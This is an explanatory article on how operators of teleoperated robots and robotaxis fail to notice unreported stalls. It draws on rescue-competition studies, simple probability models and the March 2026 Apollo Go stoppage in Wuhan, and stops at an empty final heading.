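# Operator awareness in teleoperated robots: the safety problem of stalls that the robot does not report

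## How is a robot run from a distance, and what does its operator need to know?

Teleoperation is the control or supervision of a machine by a person somewhere else, called the operator. *Still Not Solved* (Rea and Seo, 2022), a review of teleoperation interfaces, lists search and rescue, underwater and space research, inspection and repair among its uses. Driverless taxis are a more recent use. The operator cannot walk round the machine or listen to its motors, and has to judge its condition from the sensor data that the connection delivers.

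Many of these robots now do part of the work by themselves, which saves labour and lets the operator look away. But a robot can then get stuck, or keep working badly, while the only person who could help thinks it is working properly. Operator awareness, the operator's knowledge of what the robot is doing and how well it is working, is therefore a safety matter.

### From remote driving to remote assistance

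Methods of running a robot remotely differ in how much of the work the person does. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) treats automated driving as a chain of sensing, planning and acting, and sorts the methods by which parts of the chain a person replaces or corrects.

Remote driving, at one end of the range, gives the operator direct control of the robot's motion. The vehicle sends camera pictures and other sensor data over a mobile network, and the operator, usually at a steering wheel and pedals, sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. Tesla does this with its robotaxis in a restricted form. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff, and Tesla's reply (2026) describes direct control as a last resort after every other intervention. Staff may take over only when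 the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph. The aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Crashes still happen at low speed. By July 2026 Tesla had reported three that a remote human driver caused, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

In shared control, the operator drives the robot, and software on board checks each command before carrying it out. The software overrides any command that would cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road, so the robot needs a working model of its surroundings. In one design that Majstorović and colleagues describe, the software continuously scores the risk of the operator's steering and takes more control as the score rises. Four of the six road-vehicle designs in their survey had run only in simulation. Shared control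 is common in smaller machines. For example, if an operator steers Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged inspection robot, towards a wall, its obstacle avoidance holds it back.

In supervisory control, the operator gives the robot a goal or a plan instead of steering it, and the robot works out its own movements. The operator monitors progress, diagnoses faults and steps in when necessary. NASA runs its Mars rovers this way because radio signals take minutes to arrive, which makes driving by joystick impossible. Engineers send up a plan of drives and measurements, the rover carries it out, and the engineers learn the results afterwards.

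Remote assistance also leaves the robot in control of its own motion, but the operator normally steps in only after the robot requests help. The operator may click a row of points on a map for the vehicle to follow, or pick one of several paths the vehicle has computed. If the vehicle's software has classed something harmless as an obstacle, the operator can draw a polygon around it and mark the area as free. Engineers disagree about where remote driving ends and assistance begins. Majstorović and colleagues classify drawing the whole path as remote driving, as does *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024). *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of interfaces for guiding cars past road works, classifies it as assistance.

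Waymo's robotaxis use remote assistance today. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who answer specific requests from the car's driving software, which may use or reject their advice. The agents do not watch any car continuously. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox told Senator Markey that their staff, too, only advise. A Motional car stops and sends a proposed plan, which a person approves or replaces with another suggestion. May Mobility's staff also approve choices that the vehicle proposes.

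These are the companies' own descriptions, and the distinction they draw is less clear than it sounds. Waymo's letter mentions a tool with which a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane on a fast road. The company says nobody has used it outside training. The software also doesn't always filter out bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the companies' replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

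An operator's awareness depends heavily on who starts the exchange. A remote driver is already looking at the screen and has a good chance of noticing when the car does not respond to the steering wheel. A remote assistant may be looking at another vehicle, or at none, until a request arrives. Tesla says its staff watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but also get involved only on request. A rider in a stuck car can call for help, but if the car is empty and has sent no request, there may be no one watching it.

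### What passes over the link

Every mode depends on a two-way data link. The robot sends the operator video, sometimes sound, maps it builds from laser scans, telemetry (readings such as speed, battery charge and motor current), and requests for help. The data that designers leave out also matters. For example, Motional's agents see through the car's exterior cameras but receive no pictures or sound from the cabin.

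The operator sends commands to the robot, and fewer are needed as the robot does more for itself. Remote driving needs a continuous stream of steering and pedal positions, while remote assistance may need only a few points on a map or a single approval. Tesla's staff can also send one-off commands to move the car a short way forwards or back, unlock its doors, reboot a system or change the destination.

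Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. Waymo is careful to separate it from the time that a request takes to reach a free agent and that the agent takes to read and answer it. In remote driving the delay counts twice, because the operator sees the scene as it was a moment ago and the correction then takes another moment to get back. The distance that a vehicle covers before any correction can reach it is

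d = v × (t_down + t_person + t_up)

where v is its speed, t_down the delay from vehicle to operator, t_person the operator's reaction time and t_up the delay from operator to vehicle. Suppose that each direction takes a quarter of a second, which is within the range that robotaxi companies report, and that the operator needs one second to react. A car at 10 mph, about 4.5 metres per second, then travels 6.7 metres. Even with an operator who reacted instantly it would travel 2.2 metres.

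The same delay does little harm when the operator sends a finished path and the vehicle does the steering. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* describes this as the main advantage of path-drawing over shared control, which remains vulnerable to network problems because a person still steers from moment to moment. However, path-drawing makes driving slower and less flexible. Majstorović and colleagues note that with waypoints, the vehicle may repeatedly stop and start.

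Bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second. Video uses most of it, while telemetry messages use very little. When bandwidth drops, the picture turns coarse or freezes, but telemetry may still get through, so the operator can see a current battery reading beside an image that is a minute old.

Link loss means that messages stop arriving, either briefly or permanently. The robot then has to act without its operator. Motional and Nuro both say that their vehicles bring themselves to a safe state, while Waymo says that its cars can drive on to a suitable place to pull over. The operator can't tell from the silence alone whether the robot is working perfectly behind a thick wall or lying on its side with a broken antenna.

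### What the operator needs to know

Researchers in aviation psychology used the term "situation awareness" for a pilot's grasp of the flight. The standard account comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, who divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. For example, a pilot sees that the fuel gauge is falling, realises from the rate that a tank is leaking, and works out that the engine will stop before the plane reaches the runway. Each level depends on the one below it, so a pilot can't interpret a reading that the display doesn't show.

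An operator can fail to notice a reading even when it is on the screen. Rea and Seo point out that extra sensors do not always help, because people can attend to only so much at once. They also describe two drawbacks of letting the robot act for itself. An operator who returns from another task needs time and effort to work out the robot's situation again. And if the robot can start actions unprompted, the operator may be unable to tell whether a movement came from the robot's own software or from an earlier command.

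Jill Drury, Jean Scholtz and Holly Yanco applied the general idea to robots in *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), which drew on a robot rescue competition. They defined human-robot awareness as the operator's understanding of a robot's location, activities, status and surroundings, and of how certain that knowledge is. Status means the robot's own condition, such as the state of its battery and motors, and any faults.

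The clause on certainty is important but easy to overlook. A dot on a map may come from a satellite fix that is good to a few metres, or from counting the turns of the wheels, which becomes inaccurate as soon as the wheels slip, and the dot looks the same either way. An operator who mistakes an estimate for a measurement has no reason to check it against the camera. By the 2003 definition, that operator lacks awareness even when the dot happens to be right.

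### The failure, in four cases

The failure discussed here occurs when a robot is in difficulty and its operator does not know that it is, or does not know why. A robot that stops and sends the message "left track jammed, cable in drive wheel" has broken down, but its operator knows enough to act. A robot that stands at a closed door because it was told to wait there is not in difficulty, even if it looks odd from a distance.

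A robot in difficulty may stall or execute its task poorly. A stall is a stop or loss of progress, and it is unreported if the robot has not reported the difficulty that caused it to the operator, whether its software missed the difficulty or registered it and sent nothing. In poor execution, the robot keeps acting but is failing at its task, as when its wheels slip or its gripper repeatedly closes on air. The operator may not know that anything is wrong, or may know that something is wrong but not why. Either kind of difficulty can occur with either state of knowledge, which gives four cases.

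In an invented example, a tracked robot inspects the pump hall of a chemical plant. Each night it drives a fixed route by itself and stops at marked points to photograph gauges. Its operator sits in a control room in another town with a camera view, a map and a status line, and does other work between checks. One night someone leaves a loose cable across the floor, and the robot's left track catches on it.

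| | The operator does not know that the robot is in difficulty | The operator knows that, but does not know why |
|---|---|---|
| **Stall** | The cable jams the track and the robot stands still between two pumps. The status line still reads "inspection in progress". The operator glances at the motionless picture and takes it for a planned stop. | The operator notices that the robot has not moved for ten minutes. The camera faces forwards and the cable is under the body, so a software crash, a faulty obstacle sensor and a jammed track all look alike. |
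| **Poor execution** | The track drags the cable and slips, but keeps turning. The robot estimates its position from the turns of its tracks, so the dot on the map moves along the route while the robot itself falls behind and photographs bare wall. The operator sees the dot moving and does not open the pictures. | The operator opens the pictures and finds no gauges in them. A knocked camera, an out-of-date map or a slipping track could each be the reason. The operator settles on the camera and tells the robot to repeat the route. |

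An operator needs to know both that the robot is in difficulty and why. Operators who are unaware of the problem do nothing, while those who know about it but not its cause will probably do something, which may be wrong. For example, backing up is a sensible response to many obstacles, but if a cable is caught round the track, it can wind the cable tighter. An alarm that signals only that there is a problem would still leave the operator without the cause. Finding the cause takes evidence, such as a motor drawing heavy current while its track stands still, or images from a camera that can see under the body.

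The left and right columns do not correspond to Endsley's levels of perception and understanding. The operator who mistook a motionless picture for a planned stop perceived the picture but misunderstood it. If the video had frozen earlier, while the robot was still driving, the screen would never have shown the sign of trouble. In both cases the operator does not know that the robot is stuck. A better display might prevent the misunderstanding, but it would not supply the missing picture.

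A single incident can also change from one case to another. For example, a track might slip for a quarter of an hour before the cable pulls tight and jams it. When the operator notices that the robot has stopped and sends a technician to free it, the map shows the robot in the wrong place.

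## Why can the operator not tell a stuck robot from a normal one?

A stopped robot's camera shows the same view whatever made the robot stop. In the pump hall, the operator would see the same pipes and stretch of floor whether the robot was waiting for someone to clear its path, planning its next movement, finished with its round, or stuck. The picture would also be the same if the robot could no longer receive commands but was still sending video, or if the robot was still moving and the video had frozen on an old frame.

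Some of these situations need no action, and the others need different responses, such as freeing a stuck robot or restoring a lost connection. Frozen video is in some ways the most worrying, because the robot could still be driving without the operator seeing where.

The difference between working and stuck can be unclear even inside the robot's software. *The Irrational Machine* (2025), a study of how robot planning goes wrong, describes a failure called paralysis, in which a robot keeps evaluating its options and never moves. Suppose that two routes are almost equally good and that committing to either carries a small penalty. Each time the software replans, waiting a moment longer scores slightly better than choosing, so the robot stays put. This can happen in deployed robots when several constraints apply at once, for example when a safety check forbids slightly risky ground, a timer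 penalises detours and an energy manager penalises starting from rest. No part has broken, and a status line that reads "planning" would be correct both in the first second, when the robot is choosing a route normally, and ten minutes later, when it is stuck.

People standing next to a robot can have the same trouble. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) analyses six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. It discusses what researchers call the halting problem, in which a robot or driverless car stops suddenly and the people around it can't tell whether it is giving way to them, so they stop too and for a moment nobody moves. In some earlier recordings, driverless cars appeared to be waiting for another car, then moved off just as the other car did.

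Those onlookers could see the whole machine and everything round it, but they needed to know what the software was about to do, which a better camera would not have shown them. Physical trouble is easier for bystanders to recognise. Brown and colleagues also mention passers-by in Tallinn who helped delivery robots out of the snow, and anyone on the pavement can see snow packed round a wheel. The remote operator has neither kind of information unless the robot's designers have supplied it.

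*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists what an operator must be able to observe, including the position of the robot's body and hands, signs of the forces on its surroundings, motor temperatures and joint faults. The list also includes whether the software that runs the robot's behaviour is currently executing anything and whether anything has failed. This is a designers' checklist, not an experimental result, but those last two items would rule out several explanations for a still picture, and the operator can't get either of them from the picture.

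### Stuck robots in the rescue competitions

Much of the direct evidence comes from robot rescue competitions in the early 2000s, where researchers could film the operator's screen and the robot at the same time and compare what the operator saw with what was happening.

*Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (Scholtz, Young and colleagues, 2004) studied twelve teams at RoboCup 2003 in Padua. The teams drove robots through mock disaster sites to find dummies standing in for victims. The easiest site resembled a slightly damaged office. The hardest had holes in its upper floor, and loose bricks, gravel, rubber tubing and wire on the ground. The researchers analysed 12 runs, two semifinals and two finals from each of the best three teams. Each of these teams had a single operator, who drove the robots directly.

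The researchers looked for critical incidents, situations in which the robot could damage itself, a victim or the surroundings, and counted only those that ended badly. Two people reviewed the recordings separately and found 52 incidents between them. One reviewer or the other missed 15 of these, so both may have missed a few more. They agreed much more closely on the type of incident. For 22 incidents that both had found, their kappa was 0.926, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

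Obstacle encounters, in which something such as a snag hindered the robot on its way to a goal, were the largest group, with 26 incidents. In another 15 the robot slid, slipped or bumped into something without much delay. The remaining 12 concerned the state of the vehicle, for example a robot lying on its side or wedged under a platform. (These figures add up to 53, one more than the stated total. Obstacle encounters make up about half either way.)

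Scholtz and colleagues traced all 52 incidents to a lack of human-robot awareness, but the competition more or less excluded the other four types of awareness in their scheme. Each team had one operator, so there were no human colleagues to lose track of. The robots did not exchange information with each other, and they had no autonomy that would require them to interpret their operators' wishes. The mission was too simple for anyone to misunderstand. The researchers also had to infer what the operators knew, mostly from video, because they could not ask competitors to think aloud during a run. The study therefore shows that good operators often lost track of a robot's surroundings or condition, but not that better awareness would have prevented all 52 incidents.

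Operators in the study inferred that something was wrong when they commanded the robot to move but the picture did not change. Some also listened for the motors, which rev when a robot strains against an obstacle. These clues are indirect and reveal little about the cause. In many cases where a robot became stuck or entangled, its operator knew it was in difficulty but did not understand what was holding it. The researchers concluded that robots need some means of inspecting their own bodies.

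Execution was also poor, as some robots kept driving with debris caught in their mechanisms. The operator could go on steering without knowing how far the debris stuck out, and the robot or its load might then hit a wall or a victim.

Neither the sound of the motors nor an unchanging video picture is a dependable clue. A real disaster site may be too noisy for anyone to hear the motors. Wireless interference repeatedly degraded the video at the competition, and an operator with a bad connection can't be sure the robot has stopped when the picture stops changing.

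The unchanging picture also works as a warning only when the operator expects the view to move, as a driver does after pushing the joystick. The operator of the pump-hall robot is supervising an autonomous machine and has no particular reason to expect movement at 2:14 in the morning, so a still picture looks normal. This matters more now than it did in 2003 because, as robots take over more of the driving, their operators lose the main clue that the competition drivers relied on.

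At the 2002 American rescue competition, a small robot became trapped under Plexiglas without its operator knowing. Plexiglas is hard to see on video, and one operator drove a robot through a panel of it. *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury's study of three years of the competition, reports that teams that brought several robots in 2002 ended up operating them one at a time, which left the other robots without their operator's attention.

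In the other incident, an operator drove for several minutes with the robot's camera pointing off-centre. Nothing on the interface showed this, and the video was on a separate monitor because the team had not finished the window meant for it. The picture kept moving normally as the robot drove, but the operator was now wrong about which way was forward, and an obstacle straight ahead could have been out of view. If a robot stops with its camera off-centre, the screen may show open floor and no reason for the stop. The team added indicators of the camera's direction and zoom the following year. Scholtz and colleagues also recall runs in other competitions that went wrong because the operator did not realise where the camera was pointing.

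### Standing still is part of the work

A still picture is a poor warning that a robot is stuck, because healthy robots in search and rescue also stand still much of the time. Burke, Murphy and colleagues studied five operators during a rescue training exercise, using video of the robot's view and what the operators said to their teammates. The robots were stationary for 49% of the time.

Much of the operators' talk was an effort to work out what was going on. Of their 272 statements to teammates, 54% concerned the basic facts of the situation: 38% were about the robot's condition and how it was situated in its surroundings, 13% about the state of the environment, and 3% about the information gathered so far. Another 21% concerned navigation, and 16% concerned search strategy. Operators may well have stopped the robot to look around and think, but the researchers had not yet tested whether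 this kind of talk coincided with the pauses, and the percentages count statements rather than time spent.

The 49% figure gives a rough idea of how little a single glance is worth. Suppose that a robot has a 5% chance of being stuck at any given moment, and that a healthy one stands still 49% of the time. If the operator looks up and sees it motionless, the chance that it is stuck becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.49) ≈ 0.097

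or just under 10%. The glance has about doubled the probability, and the robot is still far more likely to be healthy.

The number used here comes from one small exercise and could be very different for other work. If a warehouse robot hardly ever pauses, for example, each stop is much stronger evidence of trouble. The operators in the exercise also had an advantage over supervisors of autonomous robots. They were driving, so when the robot stopped, they usually knew they had stopped it.

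The two operators the researchers judged most aware of their situation talked more to their teammates, including the person who managed the robot's tether, than the two judged least aware. Four people are too few to prove much, and aware operators may just have more to talk about. But tether managers supplied information about the robot and its position that an operator alone in a distant control room would have to get from the screen.

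### How long before a silent stop looks like a fault?

How long a robot has been stopped is better evidence of a fault than the fact that it stopped. Normal pauses end, while a stuck robot tends to stay where it is, so a fault becomes more likely with each second the robot doesn't move.

Suppose that 2% of a robot's stops are faults, that the robot reports none of them, and that each one lasts until somebody intervenes. The other 98% are normal pauses, which last 8 seconds on average. Suppose also that the lengths of these pauses follow an exponential distribution, which means that a pause is equally likely to end in the next second however long it has already lasted. The chance that a normal pause is still going after t seconds is then e^(−t/8). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

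P(fault | still stopped after t seconds) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × e^(−t/8))

| Time since the robot stopped | Probability that the stop is a fault |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 7% |
| 20 seconds | 20% |
| 31 seconds | 50% |
| 40 seconds | 75% |
| 55 seconds | 95% |

A stall and normal operation are equally likely when e^(t/8) equals 0.98/0.02, or 49, which happens at t = 8 × ln 49, about 31 seconds. Before that, an operator who assumes the robot is working normally will be right more often than not. The probability of a stall reaches 95% at about 55 seconds.

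One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used a rule of this kind, waiting 10 to 20 seconds before helping a robot that was stuck against a wall because it sometimes freed itself in that time. After that wait, the chance of a fault in the example would be only 7% to 20%. However, the participant could see the wall, and the formula leaves out that evidence. Acting long before the chance reaches 50% can also make sense if checking takes little effort and a stuck robot is dangerous.

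The result depends heavily on the assumptions, especially those about normal pauses. If normal pauses average 30 seconds instead of 8, the operator has to wait almost two minutes for the probability of a fault to reach 50%. A few long pauses weaken the inference even more. Suppose that nine-tenths of normal pauses still average 8 seconds, but the rest average a minute because the robot is waiting for a lift. After 55 seconds, the probability of a fault is then about one in three instead of 95%, and it reaches 95% only after four and a half minutes. A robot with varied work will have pauses like these, so a time limit that works in one building may be useless in another.

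Suppose that the robot in the original example reports nine out of ten of its faults. This is a large improvement, since the operator learns of most faults at once. But the operator also has better reason to think that a silent stop is normal, and such a stop must now last about 50 seconds, instead of 31, before it is more likely than not to be a fault. The operator will therefore take longer to suspect an unreported fault than when the robot reported none.

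### People who only watch

All of this assumes that the operator saw the robot stop and has kept track of how long it has been stopped, which is hard for people who only monitor a machine. In what human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem, people who supervise an automatic system tend to notice its failures later, and take over from it less well, than people who have been doing the work by hand.

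David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who studied the problem in automated systems including remotely operated robots, attribute it to several causes. One is that people find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Another is complacency. After a hundred uneventful nights in the pump hall, the operator has good reason to trust the robot and will probably check it less often. Monitoring also makes people process information more passively. A driver who chooses each movement can compare the picture with what they expected to see, while an observer may have no expectation. Finally, automation changes the feedback people get. For example, a driver who can no longer hear the motors loses one of the two clues that revealed trouble at RoboCup. Even after the operator notices a fault, lack of practice makes it harder to take over.

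Kaber and Endsley favoured intermediate levels of automation, which keep operators involved by leaving some of the decisions to them. The obvious drawback is that the robot was automated to free the operator for other things. It is also only a partial remedy, since even an operator driving by hand can't see a cable under the robot's body. At RoboCup 2003, operators drove their robots by hand throughout, with nothing else to do, and the researchers still recorded many incidents in which an operator lost track of the robot.

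*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes two ways operators now supervise fleets of mostly autonomous robots, such as pavement delivery robots. They either watch several camera feeds on one screen for long periods or handle exceptions when an alert arrives. Relying on alerts takes less attention, but, as with remote assistance, nobody may be watching the robot if no alert arrives.

Even an operator who watches continuously may not look at the stuck robot. Zhou and colleagues draw on earlier research that found four influences on where supervisors look: how much a view stands out, how likely they think it is that something will happen there, how valuable it is to look, and how much effort it takes. A stuck robot probably rates low on the first two. Its picture is motionless beside others that are moving, and after a quiet minute the operator has less reason to expect anything to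 happen there. The operator may well become less likely to look at the robot the longer it stands still, even though the evidence of a fault is growing. This is an inference from the general theory, and a still feed could sometimes catch the eye because the others are moving.

Operators' trust in a robot adds to the problem, even when that trust is justified. One team at the 2002 competition had two robots that could drive to a given point and avoid obstacles by themselves. The operator would send one off and turn to the other without monitoring the first. Yanco and Drury attributed this to the operator's trust in the robots' autonomy. This was efficient, but if a robot left alone stops short of its goal, the operator finds out only on turning back to it, and the picture does not show whether it stopped eight seconds or five minutes ago.

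## What harm can an unreported stall do?

Many stalls are only a nuisance. If the pump-hall robot spends a night caught on its cable, the plant probably loses one set of photographs. The harm depends on where the robot is standing, who is waiting for it or waiting behind it, and what the operator does after discovering the stall.

A failure to report mostly makes the stall longer. Its length is roughly

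T = t_notice + t_diagnose + t_clear

where t_notice is the time before the operator realises that the robot is in difficulty, t_diagnose the time needed to find the cause, and t_clear the time needed to free the robot. A prompt message about a jammed track brings the first two close to zero. It does nothing for the third, so even perfect reporting leaves the wait for a technician.

### A stop in a dangerous place

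The most obvious danger is that something hits the robot. Suppose a car is following a van at 80 km/h on an elevated road at night. The van changes lanes late and reveals a stationary robotaxi 50 metres ahead. If the car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 33 metres before it starts to slow and hits the robotaxi at about 58 km/h.

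Most drivers will see the robotaxi in time, but each vehicle that comes up behind it adds to the risk of a crash. If 20 vehicles a minute approach in that lane and one in 20,000 fails to stop or swerve, the expected number of collisions is 0.001 per minute. That adds up to 0.005 over five minutes and 0.12 over two hours. The chance of at least one crash in those two hours is about one in nine.

This is a crude estimate. A queue soon forms behind a stopped car and slows the traffic, so the risk to the robotaxi itself probably falls after the first few minutes, but the back of the queue is then also a hazard.

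### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of the road in Wuhan, China. The police started receiving calls from the public at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026).

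Other vehicles ran into robotaxis that had stalled in Wuhan. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes a driver who could not avoid hitting a stopped robotaxi on an elevated road and badly damaged the front of his vehicle. The authorities later ruled that liability was shared. Carscoops describes dashcam video of what may be the same crash and mentions at least two other collisions that day. Police reported no injuries.

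City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes what happened to two passengers. A woman surnamed Zhou got in at about 8:30 p.m. The car kept warning her of a problem and advising her not to open the door, and after more than ten minutes it stopped on an elevated road. Staff promised to send a specialist, but nobody had come after an hour and a half, and passing traffic police rescued her. A man surnamed Lu was stuck on the Third Ring Road with large trucks speeding past on both sides. His calls on the in-car phone line kept getting cut off. He eventually got through on a hotline, waited nearly an hour for a promised specialist, and then called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver around 11 p.m.

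The car doors opened, but passengers on a ring road would have stepped out into moving traffic. AP (2026) reports that one passenger in a safer spot pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and got out. The screen in that car had read, "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes."

The company's systems did not accurately show what was happening on the road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu's app still listed his trip as active, and that about half an hour passed before the car played a recorded message blaming a "network issue". According to Information Age (2026), the service cancelled one passenger's order after 10:30 p.m. while the passenger was still on an overpass. It charged Zhou the full fare. A customer service representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread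 malfunction and could look into a case only with the vehicle's number.

The remote operators who assist the cars are separate from the customer service staff and may have known much more, so Wuhan is not a proven case of unreported stalls in the strict sense. At least some of the cars had registered a fault, since their screens displayed it, but no one has disclosed whether operators received the same message. Whether they did made little difference to the passengers, because the staff they could reach did not know how many cars had stopped and sent no help for a long time.

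The police have said only that their preliminary finding is a "system malfunction". Carscoops attributes this explanation to Baidu, but Reuters and AP attribute it to the police and had no comment from Baidu.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping at once pointed to a breakdown in communication between the vehicles and the company's backend, not to a failure of the driving software. The cars almost certainly did share a cause. If 1,000 cars each broke down at random once in a hundred days, there would be about one breakdown every two and a half hours, not 100 in an evening. But a bad map or software update can also affect many cars in a fleet at once. A map fault had already suspended the Wuhan service in August 2024, according to FintecDaily's article on the service's return, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

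Some later press accounts present the lost link as fact. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (July 2026) states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal-risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. This explanation fits both Zhu's opinion and the recorded message about the network, and it may well be right, but none of these is the finding of an investigation.

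Baidu does not appear to have published a cause. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors on 18 May that Apollo Go had met "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale", but he did not mention the stoppage, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). A Wuhan transport official had said in April that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported that by early September users could call cars again in a few outer districts, but that the company had still not disclosed the cause or its remedies. 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), published on 27 November, also gives no cause, but describes road tests in one district in preparation for a staged return to commercial service.

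### Delay to urgent work

A stopped robot can also hold up people who have nothing to do with it. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked ambulances in Austin during an active shooter emergency in March 2026. That same month, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained at a hearing about the city's December blackout that responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles."

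It is unclear from these accounts whether the cars had requested help. A stopped car delays an ambulance crew behind it either way. But if the car has not reported the stall, the crew is likely to discover it before the operator does, and then has to find someone at the company who can move the car.

Sometimes the urgent task is the robot's own. Suppose a rescue robot has an hour to search ten rooms and gets stuck after 20 minutes, with three rooms done. If it reports this, the team can send another robot or a person to search the remaining seven. If it doesn't, the team will probably send nobody, because they think the robot is still searching. They could have searched those rooms without the robot, but they lose 40 minutes in which someone may be lying under the rubble.

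### Damage while the robot keeps working

During poor execution the motors keep running, so the damage can grow, as it could with the RoboCup robots that kept driving while dragging debris. In the pump hall, a slipping track could wear through the insulation of the cable under it.

Bad data may do more harm than the worn cable. The robot that photographs bare wall still files the expected number of pictures. If nobody opens them, the plant has a record of a completed inspection but no gauge readings. A pump that was starting to overheat that night would go unnoticed, and it might fail weeks later, when nobody would connect the failure with the robot.

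Some of the Wuhan cars also had problems before they stopped for good. A student told Wired that her robotaxi stopped four or five times before its final halt near a junction, according to Carscoops. Another passenger, quoted by FintecDaily, said the car was jerky as it set off but followed the right route until it turned a corner and stopped. Zhou's car warned her of a problem before it stopped on the elevated road. Nobody has confirmed that these early signs came from the same fault as the final stops. If they did, an operator or the car's own software had several minutes in some cases to end the trip on a quieter street.

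### Correcting the wrong fault

An operator who knows that the robot has stopped, but not why, has to guess. In one incident in Yanco and Drury's study, at the 2002 American rescue competition, an expert in rescue work was driving a robot when its sonar detected a hard-to-see Plexiglas panel and it correctly stopped. It seemed to the expert that the robot had stopped for no reason, so the expert overrode it and drove it through the panel.

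The expert's guess was reasonable, and better driving would not have prevented it. The robot's sonar was registering something solid ahead, but the expert could tell only that the robot would not move. Knowing about the sonar reading would have given the expert a reason to doubt the picture.

Overriding a robot can be a mistake even when the robot is usually wrong to stop. Suppose that nine out of ten refusals to advance are false alarms, that checking the reason takes one minute, and that driving into a real obstacle causes 30 minutes of repairs. Overriding without checking saves one minute but adds an average of 0.1 × 30 = 3 minutes of repairs, so the operator should check. In practice, an operator who has just seen nine false alarms in a row is unlikely to check, and if the interface offers no way to find out the reason, checking may take far longer than a minute.

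Operators with a poor view can also make the opposite mistake of leaving too much to the robot. In *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013) ran two sets of experiments on how people choose between driving a remote robot and letting it drive itself. They varied how much participants knew about the robot's situation and how reliable its automation was. With poor situation awareness, participants used the autonomy more, but task performance fell even when the automation was reliable.

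The result seems to contradict the Plexiglas incident, in which a badly informed expert operator took control away from the robot. Perhaps people who know they can't see well are glad to let the robot drive, while the expert had an apparently clear picture and no reason to distrust it. This is a guess about one incident, and the experiments did not test it. The fall in performance still matters for designers who hope to make up for a poor interface with better autonomy, because reliable autonomy did not fully do so in these experiments.

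### Trust afterwards

A stall that nobody notices is recorded as a success. Suppose that out of 100 nightly rounds, the pump-hall robot completes 93, reports failures on two, and fails without reporting it on five. The log shows 98 successes, so the operator believes that the robot fails 2% of the time when the true figure is 7%. The operator may then check on the robot less often and take longer to notice the next unreported failure.

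When operators discover the failures, they can go from trusting the robot too much to trusting it too little. An operator who finds five nights of photographs of bare wall may start watching every round in full, and then the automation saves no labour. This may continue long after an engineer has fixed the fault, especially if nobody explained it to the operator.

Passengers in Wuhan are in a similar position. By June some residents wanted the robotaxis back, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), partly because 10 kilometres cost 4 to 16 yuan, against 18 to 30 in an ordinary taxi. A passenger who had been stuck on an elevated road and received a half-price voucher as compensation was more doubtful. Neither the residents nor the passenger can know whether Baidu has fixed the fault, because the company has not explained what it was. Since August its user terms have explicitly listed network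 faults and communication failures among the risks that a rider accepts, FintecDaily reported.

The stoppage also affected other companies. According to Gioino, Beijing suspended new permits for driverless vehicles across the country within weeks, which kept firms from adding cars or entering new cities. The authorisations were in force again by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). Without a published cause, outsiders could not tell whether other fleets had the same weakness, which makes the nationwide suspension seem less harsh on companies whose cars had kept running.

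### Is a stopped robot a safe robot?

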